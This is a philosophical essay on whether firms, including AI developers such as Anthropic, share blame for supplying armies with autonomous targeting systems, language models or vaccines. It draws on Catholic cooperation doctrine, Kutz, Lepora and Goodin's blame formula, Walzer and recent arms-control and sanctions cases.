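The remaining argument is that fully autonomous weapons could remove a restraint on the government that owns them. A ruler who wants to fire on protesters or stay in office after losing an election needs many people to carry out his orders, and he may not dare to try because he cannot be sure how many might refuse. Fully autonomous weapons could do the same work with very few people. Henderson makes a similar point about war, which a government cannot carry out without enough volunteers. Asaro adds that autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, since a government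 that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less political opposition.

Soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, but the argument holds as long as a ruler has to consider that they might refuse.

Engineers might be able to build a weapon that refuses unlawful orders, since Claude's training already leads it to decline some requests. However, the D.C. Circuit counted restrictions of this kind as evidence that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and most governments would presumably rather buy weapons that obey. Whoever trained such a weapon would also decide which orders count as unlawful. The power to refuse would then pass from thousands of soldiers to one company, which is close to what Zegart feared.

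Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) says that Anthropic's proposed terms partly address the worry about democracy by keeping a human in the "kill chain," the series of decisions that leads to a strike. The terms address it only partly because the worry is about how many people a ruler needs to cooperate, and requiring a human to approve each attack does not set that number. If one operator approved every strike by five hundred drones, the requirement would be met, but the ruler would need to find only one willing person.

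### What kind of reason did Anthropic give?

Of the four arguments, only the reliability argument, which Anthropic gave, stops applying as machines improve. The responsibility gap may widen as machines become more independent. The dignity argument is unaffected, since Asaro and Heyns already assume a machine that performs well. The worry about tyranny gets worse, because a weapon that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to a tyrant.

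A refusal based on reliability is therefore a postponement. There is nothing wrong with that; a drug company also behaves well when it holds back a medicine until the trials are finished. But a firm that refuses to build autonomous weapons on this ground should be able to say roughly what result would satisfy it, such as fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers cause in comparable conditions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its refusal is temporary or permanent.

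The reliability argument can also support supplying autonomous weapons. Heyns suggests that if technology makes targeting more accurate, commanders may have a duty to use it. If fully autonomous weapons came to spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed, a firm that cared only about reliability would have a reason to supply them. Its continued refusal would lead to avoidable deaths, much as withholding a vaccine does.

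Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable fits this reason well but fits badly with the claim that building them is wrong. By making this offer, someone who accepts the dignity argument would be helping to improve a weapon that violates dignity, and someone who fears tyranny would be removing one of the few practical obstacles to it. One could consistently hold that the weapons are wrong but coming anyway, and that a careful developer should make them less bad, but Amodei did not give this as his reason. His demand for oversight and guardrails comes closer to a lasting objection, but he said they "don't exist today," which suggests that he expects someone to build them.

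Reliability is also the least distinctive of the four reasons, because an unreliable model should not run a dialysis machine either. On this argument, the weapon differs only in how much harm its mistakes do, which calls for more caution of an ordinary kind. A firm that thinks there is something special about machines that kill has to rely on one of the other arguments.

### The Geneva decision of November 21, 2026

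International law could have relieved suppliers of some of this by banning the weapons, but no treaty does so yet. States have discussed the question for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, seven states including Austria and Brazil proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

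They got something weaker. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument," and states will then decide whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of bargaining. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but JURIST's account of the result agrees with his.

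The wording affects which of the four arguments the rules could reflect. A draft from earlier in the week would have had the instrument mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary. Existing law requires attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, and a good enough machine could meet those requirements. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply however good the machine was. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control." Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should take the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

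The experts may still propose a binding protocol, and states that want a treaty sooner can try to negotiate one elsewhere. Until either effort succeeds, a supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" clause agrees in advance to any fully autonomous weapon that its customer's lawyers consider compatible with the general laws of war. A supplier with a lasting objection to such weapons will have to write the prohibition into the contract.

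## When does a supplier share the blame for what a customer does?

A firm may be convinced that fully autonomous weapons are wrong and still wonder whether it would share the blame for their use. Its staff will not kill anybody themselves, and army officers will decide where to send the drones. A firm that refuses on moral grounds to build them therefore needs to explain why supplying the weapons would make it partly responsible for the wrong the army does with them.

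Catholic moral theologians ask first whether the helper wants the wrong to happen. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz asks whether the helper takes part in it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin ask whether the helper knowingly contributes to it. If fully autonomous weapons are wrong, all three approaches count against building the targeting system, but they differ on the open sale.

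### Helping with and without the same aim

Catholic writers distinguish formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. A person cooperates formally when he shares the wrongdoer's intention, and materially when he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but whether material cooperation is wrong depends largely on how close the help comes to the act. These writers often cite the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori, and *Two Factors in the Analysis of Cooperation in Evil* (Flannery, 2013) sets out to explain his use of the terms.

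Most of the worked examples come from hospitals, and readers can use them without sharing the Church's view of abortion. Health Care Ethics USA describes a nurse who does not want an abortion to happen. If she hands the doctor instruments during the procedure, her cooperation is "immediate," which the journal also counts as wrong. If she only sedates the patient beforehand, it is "mediate" but still "proximate." A front-office nurse who fills out the admission forms cooperates remotely. In a 2013 summary, the National Catholic Bioethics Center (NCBC) stresses that this distance is causal, not physical. A janitor who cleans a laboratory that he knows is used for in vitro fertilization therefore cooperates remotely, even though he works in the room. The center adds that indirect help needs a proportionate reason, meaning a large enough good to achieve or evil to avoid.

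The center's definition of immediate cooperation is less helpful, and causal distance is a better guide. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil* defines it as taking part in circumstances without which the act could not occur. Taken literally, this would make the electricity company an immediate cooperator in a wrongful operation, but not a nurse whose colleague could have passed the forceps. It would also make a chip maker an immediate cooperator in every strike by a drone that needs its chips.

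National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* gives an example closer to the open sale. Someone who delivers telephone books does not intend for anyone to use them to arrange an abortion, and his help is so remote that he does nothing wrong. A telephone book is about as general-purpose as a product can be. But he has no reason to suspect any particular household, whereas the firm in the open sale has formed a belief about this particular army. If he knew that one household wanted the book to find a victim's address, he could hardly deliver it with a clear conscience.

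(Catholic writers have also applied these ideas to vaccines, but with the worry running the other way. *Avoiding Illicit Cooperation with Evil* (2021) considers vaccines that have some connection with abortion, where the possible wrong lies in the product's history. In the vaccine case here, it lies in what the patients will do next.)

### Taking part and contributing

Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) deals with wrongs for which causal distance can't measure a person's responsibility. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, describes his main example, the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About eight thousand men flew in a thousand planes, and just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown. Each crewman can truthfully say that he made no difference, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make, no crewman is responsible for the bombing.

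Kutz replies with the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. According to the principle, if I intentionally participate in a wrong that others do, I am accountable for all of it, "independently of the actual difference I make." To participate, I need only intend to do my part in something we do together, as when you buy the wine and I buy the cheese for a picnic.

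The firm that builds the targeting system easily meets this condition, because its work makes sense only as part of the army's plan to attack targets. The open sale is harder to judge. Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, lists contracts, along with conspiracies and jobs, among the ways people join in a common pursuit, but the firm and the army might jointly pursue only the delivery of some software. Kutz also says that his principle lacks its usual basis when many people each add a little pollution, because they are not acting together. A chip maker whose products reach an army through three distributors seems closer to one of these polluters than to a member of a bomber crew.

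Lepora and Goodin think Kutz conflates participating with contributing. In their account, one participates in a project from the inside and contributes to it from the outside. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. They hold that knowingly and voluntarily contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the helper neither joins in nor wants the wrong to succeed.

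In Lepora and Goodin's best example, a wife wants to drug her husband so that she can see her lover, and she offers a doctor a huge sum for the prescription. The doctor has no interest in the affair, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin still call him clearly complicit.

Most suppliers resemble this doctor, since they want the money and have nothing against the victims. An account that required a shared aim would excuse nearly every arms dealer, which is a good reason to prefer Lepora and Goodin's account for commercial sales. Their account also covers the open sale, at least if the firm knows enough about what the army will do.

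Lepora and Goodin reserve a harsher category, co-principals, for people who carry out a wrong together. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* illustrates the boundary with two cases. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to harm that others later do with it. Consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By this standard, the firm that builds the targeting system may also be a co-principal, and the case against it is in one way stronger than the case against a gunsmith, because its software will pick the targets. But the army alone decides whether and where to launch the drones, so treating the firm as an accomplice is more lenient and perhaps fairer.

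### A formula for blame

For accomplices, Lepora and Goodin offer a formula:

> Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- **Responsibility** depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that he was contributing, and knew that the act was wrong. If any of these is missing, responsibility is zero, though "knew" includes what he could and should have known.
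- **Badness** is how bad the wrong itself is, which Lepora and Goodin keep separate from how blameworthy the wrongdoer is.
- **Contribution** covers how central the help was, how close it came to the wrong in the causal chain, whether the helper could reverse it, when it came, and how far he made the plan or adapted to it.
- **Shared purpose** is how far the helper's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly he holds them, and how far they guide what he does.

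Responsibility multiplies everything else. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it. Shared purpose comes in by addition, so a helper can be to blame without it. (One oddity is that badness does not multiply the second term. Unless the number for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is, sharing a pickpocket's aim adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's.)

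The following numbers for the four cases are illustrative. Responsibility and contribution are scored from 0 to 1, and badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10. The wrong is that the army's drones kill people the army should have spared, and none of the firms wants that.

| Case | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targeting system | 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 6.3 |
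| The open sale | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| The restricted sale | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The vaccine | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |

The model sellers get lower numbers for responsibility because they know only that the army may use the model in weapons, or may break its promise not to. The vaccine maker believes the same thing about the army as the weapon maker does, and it knows that healthy soldiers fight, so the vaccine and the targeting system don't differ in what their makers know. They don't differ in badness or purpose either. The targeting system's score is fourteen times the vaccine's only because it contributes more.

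The vaccine's contribution of 0.05 is open to dispute. It is low because many decisions separate a vaccination from a killing, but centrality can raise it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong couldn't happen without it in any suitably nearby possible world. A vaccine against a mild flu isn't essential in this sense, but one against a disease that would put the whole brigade in bed is essential to everything the brigade does next. If this raises the vaccine's contribution to 0.4, it scores 3.6, three times as much as the open sale.

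This is a problem for anyone who defends the vaccine maker by saying that it contributes too little to the wrong. As the disease gets worse, that defense gets weaker, but withholding the vaccine also seems more monstrous. One could insist that closeness counts for much more than centrality, since the formula doesn't specify their weights, but this looks like choosing the weights to get the desired verdict.

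### Designing for a use and foreseeing it

Someone who supplies telephone books only foresees that somebody may misuse one, whereas a firm that makes a targeting system designs it for attacks.

If an autonomous targeting system flies over a column of enemy vehicles and attacks none of them, its engineers have a bug to fix, whereas a firm that sold the army a language model has nothing to fix if the army never connects it to a weapon. Whatever the engineers feel about the attacks, they have to choose training images, run tests and correct misses with attacks in mind. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply Lepora and Goodin's factors to fertility clinics. One of the factors they list as making complicity worse is how far a shared purpose guides the helper's actions.

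Still, the engineers may hope that the drones are never used, much as the doctor hopes that the wife will lose her prescription. They would then be working toward an attack they don't want. Whether they share a wrongful purpose depends on what is wrong with the weapon.

Under the reliability argument, the moral wrong is that the weapon kills the wrong people. Engineers who write targeting software try to prevent that, so a firm that expects them to fall short foresees the wrong but doesn't intend it. Under the dignity argument, the wrong is that a machine kills someone when no human being has considered whether he should die, and the system's designers intend it to do this. National Catholic Register says that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives cooperates formally, because he intends his patient to use them. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts the dignity argument should regard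 the targeting firm as a formal cooperator. Raising the firm's rating for shared purpose to 5 increases its score from 6.3 to 10.8 and leaves the other three scores unchanged.

Because Amodei relied mainly on the reliability argument, his case against supplying the weapon has to rest on the harm he foresees, and the purpose factor adds little to it.

His offer to help make such weapons more reliable has a parallel in farming. The philosopher Adam Shriver, a vegan who wants factory farming to end, has argued for editing farm animals' genes so that they suffer less from pain. *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* holds that supporting such editing probably makes people complicit in keeping factory farms going, though Shriver is less complicit than scientists who want to help farms get more meat from each animal. Someone who thinks fully autonomous weapons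 are wrong in themselves could make a similar argument about Anthropic's offer.

Design also affects which excuses a supplier can offer. A firm that writes targeting code cannot claim it didn't know what the code was for. Nor can it point to schools and hospitals that benefit from the code, because a targeting system has no civilian users.

### When the general product does more

A firm can still be to blame for selling a general-purpose product. Suppose the army fits the targeting system to a dozen drones, finds that they work badly in rain and hardly ever launches them. Headquarters, however, starts using the language model to rank targets for every strike in the war, and tired officers approve whatever is at the top of the list. If the targeting system's contribution drops to 0.1 and the language model's rises to 0.5, their scores become 0.9 and 3, and the firm that sold the language model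 is now more to blame than the firm that built the targeting system.

A general-purpose product has many uses, but it can still be indispensable to one of them.

The seller could reply that it only sold a standard product at the standard price. Lawyers call this "neutral business assistance," and *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* describes the question of when it becomes complicity as unresolved. Morally, the reply is weak once the seller knows how the army uses the model, because the doctor's pills were a standard product too. The seller also isn't clearly less to blame because the army could have bought a similar model elsewhere. *An ethical defense of safer supply* draws on an analysis of complicity under which a person who sells a murderer his gun is complicit even if the murderer could have got one from somebody else.

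### Suppliers who would rather not know

In Lepora and Goodin's account, a supplier can't reduce its blame by choosing not to ask what a customer does, because the account also considers what the supplier could and should have known. Nobody has a duty to know what they had no way of finding out. But a supplier should take the time and make the effort to learn some of what it could find out, presumably including how an army uses its product to kill people.

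Suppose two firms sell the army the same model on the same terms. One asks how headquarters uses it and gets no answer. The other tells its sales staff never to ask. Both know equally little about the targets, but the first has tried to find out and has learned that its customer won't say. If the army would have answered the second firm, that firm is as responsible as if it had heard the answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a long debate over whether people can be to blame for a wrong they were not aware of doing. Even someone who thinks they cannot may blame the second firm if it told its staff not to ask because it suspected what the answer would be.

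Anthropic could not see how its customers used Claude Gov. A supplier in that position knows when it signs the contract that it will be unable to check much of what happens later, so it can't treat its ignorance as bad luck.

Individual employees can avoid knowledge too. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) discusses people who fail or refuse to see what their work contributes to. Pauer-Studer recounts two of Kutz's examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as consumer products. In the other, Miriam, who leans toward pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably end up in weapons. The Defense Department funds the research, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, and that Miriam cannot plausibly maintain her story because her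 work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

Pauer-Studer objects that some people keep up such stories without trouble. She would ask whether a person's description of the job makes sense given the institution's aims and rules, rather than whether the person can live with it. Her test seems better suited to companies, which have no real psychology. A vendor that calls itself a neutral toolmaker while its military sales team demonstrates strike planning would fail the test, even if its executives sincerely believed the description.

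### An army that does no wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the army is doing something wrong. In their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. If the army does nothing wrong, badness is zero and there is no wrongful purpose to share, so both halves of the formula are zero. The suppliers of an army that fights a just war by lawful and otherwise decent means therefore share no blame, whether they sell it vaccines or artillery shells.

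The supplier's opinion does not settle whether there is a wrong. *Bioethics in Brief* notes that people can cooperate formally with someone who sees nothing wrong in what he is doing, because what matters is whether he intends something that is in fact wrong. The converse should also hold. The firm in the four cases sincerely believes that the army will misuse fully autonomous weapons, but if it is mistaken, selling would not have made it an accomplice to any wrong. Still, the firm has to decide before anybody can be sure, and a reasonable fear can justify a refusal that turns out to have been unnecessary.

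According to the dignity argument, every killing by a fully autonomous weapon is wrong, even in a just war and against a lawful target. A supplier who objects only to this method can refuse to build the targeting system for an army he admires and still sell that army everything else. But if the war itself is unjust, translation, payroll and truck repairs all contribute to it, so a supplier has some reason to sell the army nothing. Anthropic did not object to the military's work in general, so complicity gave it no reason to withdraw altogether.

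### When complicity is the right choice

The formula measures what Lepora and Goodin call *pro tanto* blame, the blame that attaches to a contribution before anyone considers the good it does. A contribution with a high score may therefore still be justified. According to a 2013 review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, they set the threshold for complicity low so that people will recognize early that they have "a case to answer."

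The book opens with a young soldier asking Lepora, after she gave a medical talk in a poor country at war, whether he should use condoms when he took part in rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether this had made her complicit in what he did afterwards. Perhaps it had, to some small degree. But a condom could spare his victims an infection, and it is hard to see how refusing to answer would have helped them. Lepora and Goodin would rather admit that such help contributes to a wrong and then defend it than deny that it contributes because the intentions were good.

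The Catholic account allows this kind of defense for remote help if there is a proportionate reason, but never for formal cooperation. This distinction matters most for the targeting system. If the dignity argument is right and the firm cooperates formally, then on the Catholic account it may not build the system even to win a just war. On Lepora and Goodin's account, winning might outweigh a very high score. The reviewer expects some readers to find them too liberal on this point.

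Stanbury and colleagues add that a complicit person owes some response, such as challenging the practice or reducing their part in it. The restricted sale is one such response. The vaccine maker can defend itself by pointing to the people it keeps alive. The worse the disease, the more people the vaccine saves and the more it contributes to the army's wrongs. The firm in the open sale can point only to faster paperwork and translated documents, but with a score of 1.2 it may not need a much stronger defense.

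## Why does withholding a vaccine seem worse than withholding a weapon?

A vaccine against a serious disease can contribute a good deal to what an army does next, so its maker cannot defend the sale by saying that the vaccine played only a small part. Most people would still want the firm to sell it. One explanation is that soldiers need protection from disease just as everyone does, whereas they need a targeting system only to fight.

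### What soldiers need to fight and what they need to live

The best-known version of this thought comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In discussing which civilians an enemy may attack, Walzer separates workers who make what soldiers need to fight from "those who make what they need to live, like all the rest of us." He says that although an army has to eat, its weapons are what make it an army. On his view, an enemy may attack workers in a tank factory, though only at the factory and only when military necessity requires it, but may not attack workers in a food plant, even one that makes only army rations. He puts people who make clothing and medical supplies in the same group as food workers, because everyone needs these things in peacetime too.

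Walzer distinguishes what soldiers need to fight from what they need to live. A targeting system clearly belongs in the first category and a vaccine in the second, but a language model doesn't fit either. Offices need translation and paperwork done in peacetime as much as in war, yet nobody needs a language model to live. Trucks and telephones are hard to classify for the same reason. Walzer himself thought the distinction was plausible but perhaps "too finely drawn."

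The philosopher Cécile Fabre, in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009), points out that to fight, an army needs food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care as well as weapons. In her view, a civilian's liability to attack depends on how much she contributes to unjustified killing and how responsible she is for it, regardless of whether she supplies guns or food. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, quote some of her examples. Tightening screws on tank engines or designing a tiny part of a gun contributes too little to make someone liable to attack. Driving a truckload of munitions to an armored division might contribute enough, and so might driving a truckload of protective clothing.

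Walzer could reply that the cook does for the soldier only what he would do for a miner. But it is hard to see why that should matter if the cook knows that this particular soldier will shoot villagers after the meal.

Other philosophers have looked for different ways to protect doctors and cooks. Jeff McMahan grants that an army medic's work is one of the reasons a soldier can keep fighting, but he considers it "too remote" to be an act of war. Seth Lazar doubts that any threshold of responsibility can separate most soldiers from most civilians, because one low enough to make most soldiers on the unjust side liable will also make most of its civilians liable, and one high enough to spare the civilians will spare most of the soldiers. Helen Frowe accepts that civilians who intentionally contribute to an unjust war forfeit their right not to be harmed, but she thinks many of them are still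 protected because attackers can't identify them or can't hit them without killing innocent people nearby.

Beebee and Kaiserman complain that this debate relies on intuitions about which contributions are large, and they propose a measure. When several events together cause an effect, each one gets a share:

> Share of event *i* = P(effect | event *i*, background) ÷ the sum of P(effect | event *j*, background) over all the events

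An event has a large share in an outcome if it was nearly enough on its own to bring it about. For example, a wrongful drone strike might have required both targeting software and a healthy crew, who had been vaccinated against a disease. The figures here are invented. If the disease is mild, the chance of the strike given the software might be 0.9, because the crew would probably have stayed well without the vaccine. The chance given the vaccine might be 0.3, because the army would have struggled to find the software elsewhere. Dividing each chance by their sum, 1.2, gives the software a share of 0.75 and the vaccine 0.25. If the disease is severe, the chance given the software might drop to 0.2, which lowers the software's share to 0.4 and raises the vaccine's to 0.6.

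Beebee and Kaiserman take no position on whether such shares affect anyone's liability. But they agree with Fabre that causal contribution alone doesn't clearly distinguish doctors from munitions workers. A vaccine maker that wants to be treated differently from a weapon maker will need another argument.

### From attacking a supplier to refusing to supply

These philosophers are all discussing whom an army may kill, and their conclusions do not transfer directly to a firm deciding whether to sell. If Walzer is right, the enemy must not bomb an army cook's kitchen, but that doesn't oblige the cook to keep working if he comes to hate the war. Killing a person requires a far stronger justification than declining to work for someone, so a supplier can be immune from attack and still be free to stop supplying the army.

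The debate about workers' immunity is more helpful for showing when supplying is wrong. If making shells for an unjust war is bad enough for a worker to lose her immunity, she presumably ought to stop making them. But refusing to supply the vaccine would be wrong only if someone has a claim to it that outweighs the firm's wish to stay out of the army's business.

*Crying Havok and (Re)claiming Rights* describes how the debate has recently expanded from people who kill to people who save others or fail to save them. A doctor who cures an unjust soldier may then bear some responsibility for the people that soldier later shoots. This suggests that the vaccine maker has a real reason to refuse, which the patients' claims must be strong enough to outweigh.

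### Who has a claim to rescue?

In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can pull her out while only muddying his clothes. Almost everyone thinks he must. The duty is strong because the child will otherwise die, the rescue requires little sacrifice, and nobody else is there. A firm with vaccine in its warehouse is in much the same position, except that the army will pay for the vaccine. The only serious drawback for the firm is that it would be helping the army.

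Walzer's discussion of the *Laconia* bears on whether that duty extends to soldiers. A German submarine sank the liner off West Africa in 1942 while it was carrying 268 British servicemen and their families, along with 1,800 Italian prisoners. Admiral Doenitz ordered a large rescue, but after Allied planes attacked the rescuing submarines, he told his captains to save only the Italians and abandon the British, including the women and children. Walzer condemns this order because the Germans had put those civilians in the water and so had a duty to help them. He is more lenient about leaving enemy combatants in the sea while a battle continues, because soldiers need not risk their lives for their enemies.

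The vaccine maker didn't cause the disease, so it doesn't have the submariners' special duty to repair what they had done. But it also lacks their excuse for leaving soldiers to die, because its staff run no risk by shipping vials.

*Medical Sanctions Against Russia*, a bioethics article about restricting medical exports, takes a less generous view of soldiers. It argues that civilians have a right to adequate health care, as do soldiers too badly injured to return to duty, and that prisoners are entitled to the care their captors give their own troops. Soldiers who are still fighting have no such claim. If this is right, healthy recruits have the weakest claim of anyone in the vaccine case, though conscripts have done little to deserve illness. However, the article is about states trying to stop an aggressor, and a private firm is not at war with its customers.

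We can test how much the soldiers matter by taking them out of the case. American export rules for Russia come close to doing this for some medical products, because exporters have to certify that the buyer will use the products to treat civilian patients in a civilian facility. A vaccine maker could offer doses on similar terms.

A large part of the horror at withholding a vaccine seems to come from the harm to civilians, who have no share in an army's plans and lose their protection because of what somebody else may do. A firm that sold doses for villagers but withheld them from troops would shock people less than one that sold none. Selling only for villagers might still be wrong, because soldiers with a contagious disease will pass it to them, and an army that wants the doses may take them.

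### Letting people die

Most people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but this distinction does not explain why withholding a vaccine seems worse than withholding a weapon. A firm that withholds either product does not infect or shoot anybody, but allows whatever harm the product would have prevented. If anything, the distinction makes the vaccine maker look better than expected, because letting people die of measles is a case of allowing harm.

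A firm that refuses to supply an army with a targeting system has a stronger excuse for the deaths it allows than a firm that refuses to supply a vaccine. The weapon maker can say that supplying the system would mean taking part in killing, which is worse than failing to save someone. The vaccine maker would be treating people, and any killing would come later and by other means. How much weaker its excuse is depends on how far the army's plans rely on the vaccine.

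Refusing to supply something can also become a way of doing harm. A company that holds a patent on a vaccine, declines to sell it, and sues anyone else who makes it resembles a man who won't enter the pond and holds back the people who try. Stopping an existing supply is another hard case. Patients who have taken a company's insulin for years may have passed up alternatives because they trusted the company to keep supplying it. If the company then stops, it is partly responsible for the danger they are in.

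Being the only supplier matters for a similar reason. If ten strong swimmers are standing around the pond, each can hope that another will go in, but a lone swimmer cannot excuse himself by pointing to others, because the child's life depends on him. The same is true of the only firm with a working vaccine, though a government would need a separate argument to justify forcing it to produce doses. The point also applies outside medicine, since one firm might be the only source of an air defense system.

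### Vaccines that serve a war

In 1998 the United States began a program to vaccinate all its troops against anthrax because it feared an enemy would use the bacterium as a weapon. Few soldiers would catch anthrax without such an attack. By Walzer's peacetime test, the vaccine therefore belongs with gas masks, among the things soldiers need in order to fight.

Whether a firm would be right to refuse an army anthrax vaccine depends on what the army plans to do, not just on the fact that the vaccine is a medicine. If the army merely fears an attack, refusing leaves soldiers exposed to a horrible death, and it seems about as bad as withholding any other vaccine. If the army plans to spread anthrax itself and wants to protect its own men first, the firm should certainly refuse, because the doses would be part of the attack. American export controls reflect this worry. According to *Medical Sanctions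 Against Russia*, they ban outright the export of medical products for developing chemical or biological weapons, and the ban can cover vaccines.

The Central Intelligence Agency put a vaccine to a different military use. While searching for Osama bin Laden, it hired a Pakistani doctor to give out hepatitis B vaccine, apparently to collect DNA from the compound where it suspected he was hiding, according to KFF's *Public Health School Deans Condemn CIA’s Use Of Fake Vaccination Campaign*. The ruse obtained no DNA from bin Laden's children, according to the Center for Global Development's *White House Bans CIA Use of Vaccine Programs as Cover* (2014), and the doctor went to prison. After the story came out, some areas of Pakistan banned vaccination teams, killers targeted health workers, and polio cases rose.

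In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama about the CIA's fake vaccination campaign. According to Summers and Morrison in *Fake CIA Vaccine Campaign*, his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied in May 2014 that the CIA's policy since August 2013 had been not to use vaccination programs, their workers or genetic material from them for intelligence.

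The CIA needed the vaccine because people trust vaccines. That trust gets a nurse with a cooler into houses that a spy can't enter, regardless of the injection's medical effect. A manufacturer that learned of the plan could have refused the order without leaving anyone sick, provided that ordinary clinics kept their stock. Refusing might even have saved lives by protecting other vaccination drives from suspicion. In this case, refusing to supply a vaccine is the humane choice because the firm can refuse one use while continuing to supply patients.

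### Medicine for Russia after 2022

Drug companies faced a version of this choice when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Pfizer said that ending deliveries to Russia would cause "significant patient suffering and potential loss of life," especially among children and the elderly (Reuters, *Pfizer, Bayer to maintain drug supply to Russia*, 2022). It stopped launching new clinical trials there and, according to Griffin's *Pfizer pauses clinical trials in Russia* (2022), promised its Russian subsidiary's profits to Ukraine relief. KFF Health News' *Which Companies Aren’t Exiting Russia?* reported that even the biotech executives who called for cutting business ties with Russia exempted food and medicine. Governments tend to make the same exemptions even in comprehensive sanctions, while arms embargoes single out weapons, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic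 Sanctions* notes.

The companies did withhold some medical products. According to Meduza's *Russia's new drug problem* (2022), Eli Lilly stopped selling the erectile dysfunction drug Cialis, AbbVie stopped selling Botox, and GSK stopped sending some vitamins. A Russian civilian who went without Botox was as innocent as one who needed chemotherapy. The obvious difference is that the chemotherapy patient had much more to lose.

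The bioethicist Art Caplan argued that ordinary Russians should lose products they use to stay well, so that they would turn their anger on their government. *Medical Sanctions Against Russia* objects that most civilians pose no threat and can rarely change policy in wartime, especially under an authoritarian regime. This is a good objection, and Caplan's proposal also differs from a refusal to be complicit because he would use patients' suffering as a means of pressure. A firm that only wants to stay out of the war doesn't need patients to suffer and should be glad if they find the drug elsewhere.

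Russia could probably have replaced some imported drugs. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye said there were enough alternatives to Roche's and Novartis's essential drugs, Swissinfo reported. Medical equipment was harder to replace. Russia imported about three quarters of it in 2021, and one manufacturer said that certain machines would not run without original factory reagents.

The companies also used their humanitarian defense to justify a good deal of ordinary business. B4Ukraine's *Pharma companies tend to use the “essential medicines” term* cites KSE Institute figures showing that, of 112 foreign health care companies in Russia, 14 left, 35 scaled back or withheld investment and 63 carried on as usual. B4Ukraine campaigns for withdrawal, but it is right that companies call far more drugs "essential" than the World Health Organization does. A company that invokes a duty of rescue should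 be able to say who would be worse off without its product and by how much.

Giving away the profits, as Pfizer promised to do, addresses a separate worry about war profiteering. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, argues that people who profit from an unjust war can be liable to attack even if they contribute nothing to it. A company that sells the same cancer drugs in war and peace is hardly a war profiteer. One that earns more because army hospitals need more antibiotics might be, and donating the extra money would let it help treat the wounded without profiting from the war.

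### Weapons that protect people

If a vaccine matters because innocent people will die without it, a weapon can matter for the same reason. For example, an aggressor might fire missiles at a city, and only a system that selects its own targets could react in time. If the one firm that can supply the system refuses, thousands of civilians who have done nothing wrong will die. This looks just as bad as withholding the vaccine, and the firm could not reasonably justify it to the survivors by citing a policy against weapons.

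An interceptor is an easy case because it can protect a city by destroying missiles, without killing anyone. Drones that hunt the missile crews would protect the same city by killing people. If those crews are attacking unjustly, McMahan and Frowe would say that they have lost their right not to be killed, and a firm that supplies the drones may be helping with something permissible. The firm could still object that a machine should not choose whom to kill, but it would then have to explain why this objection outweighs the lives in the city.

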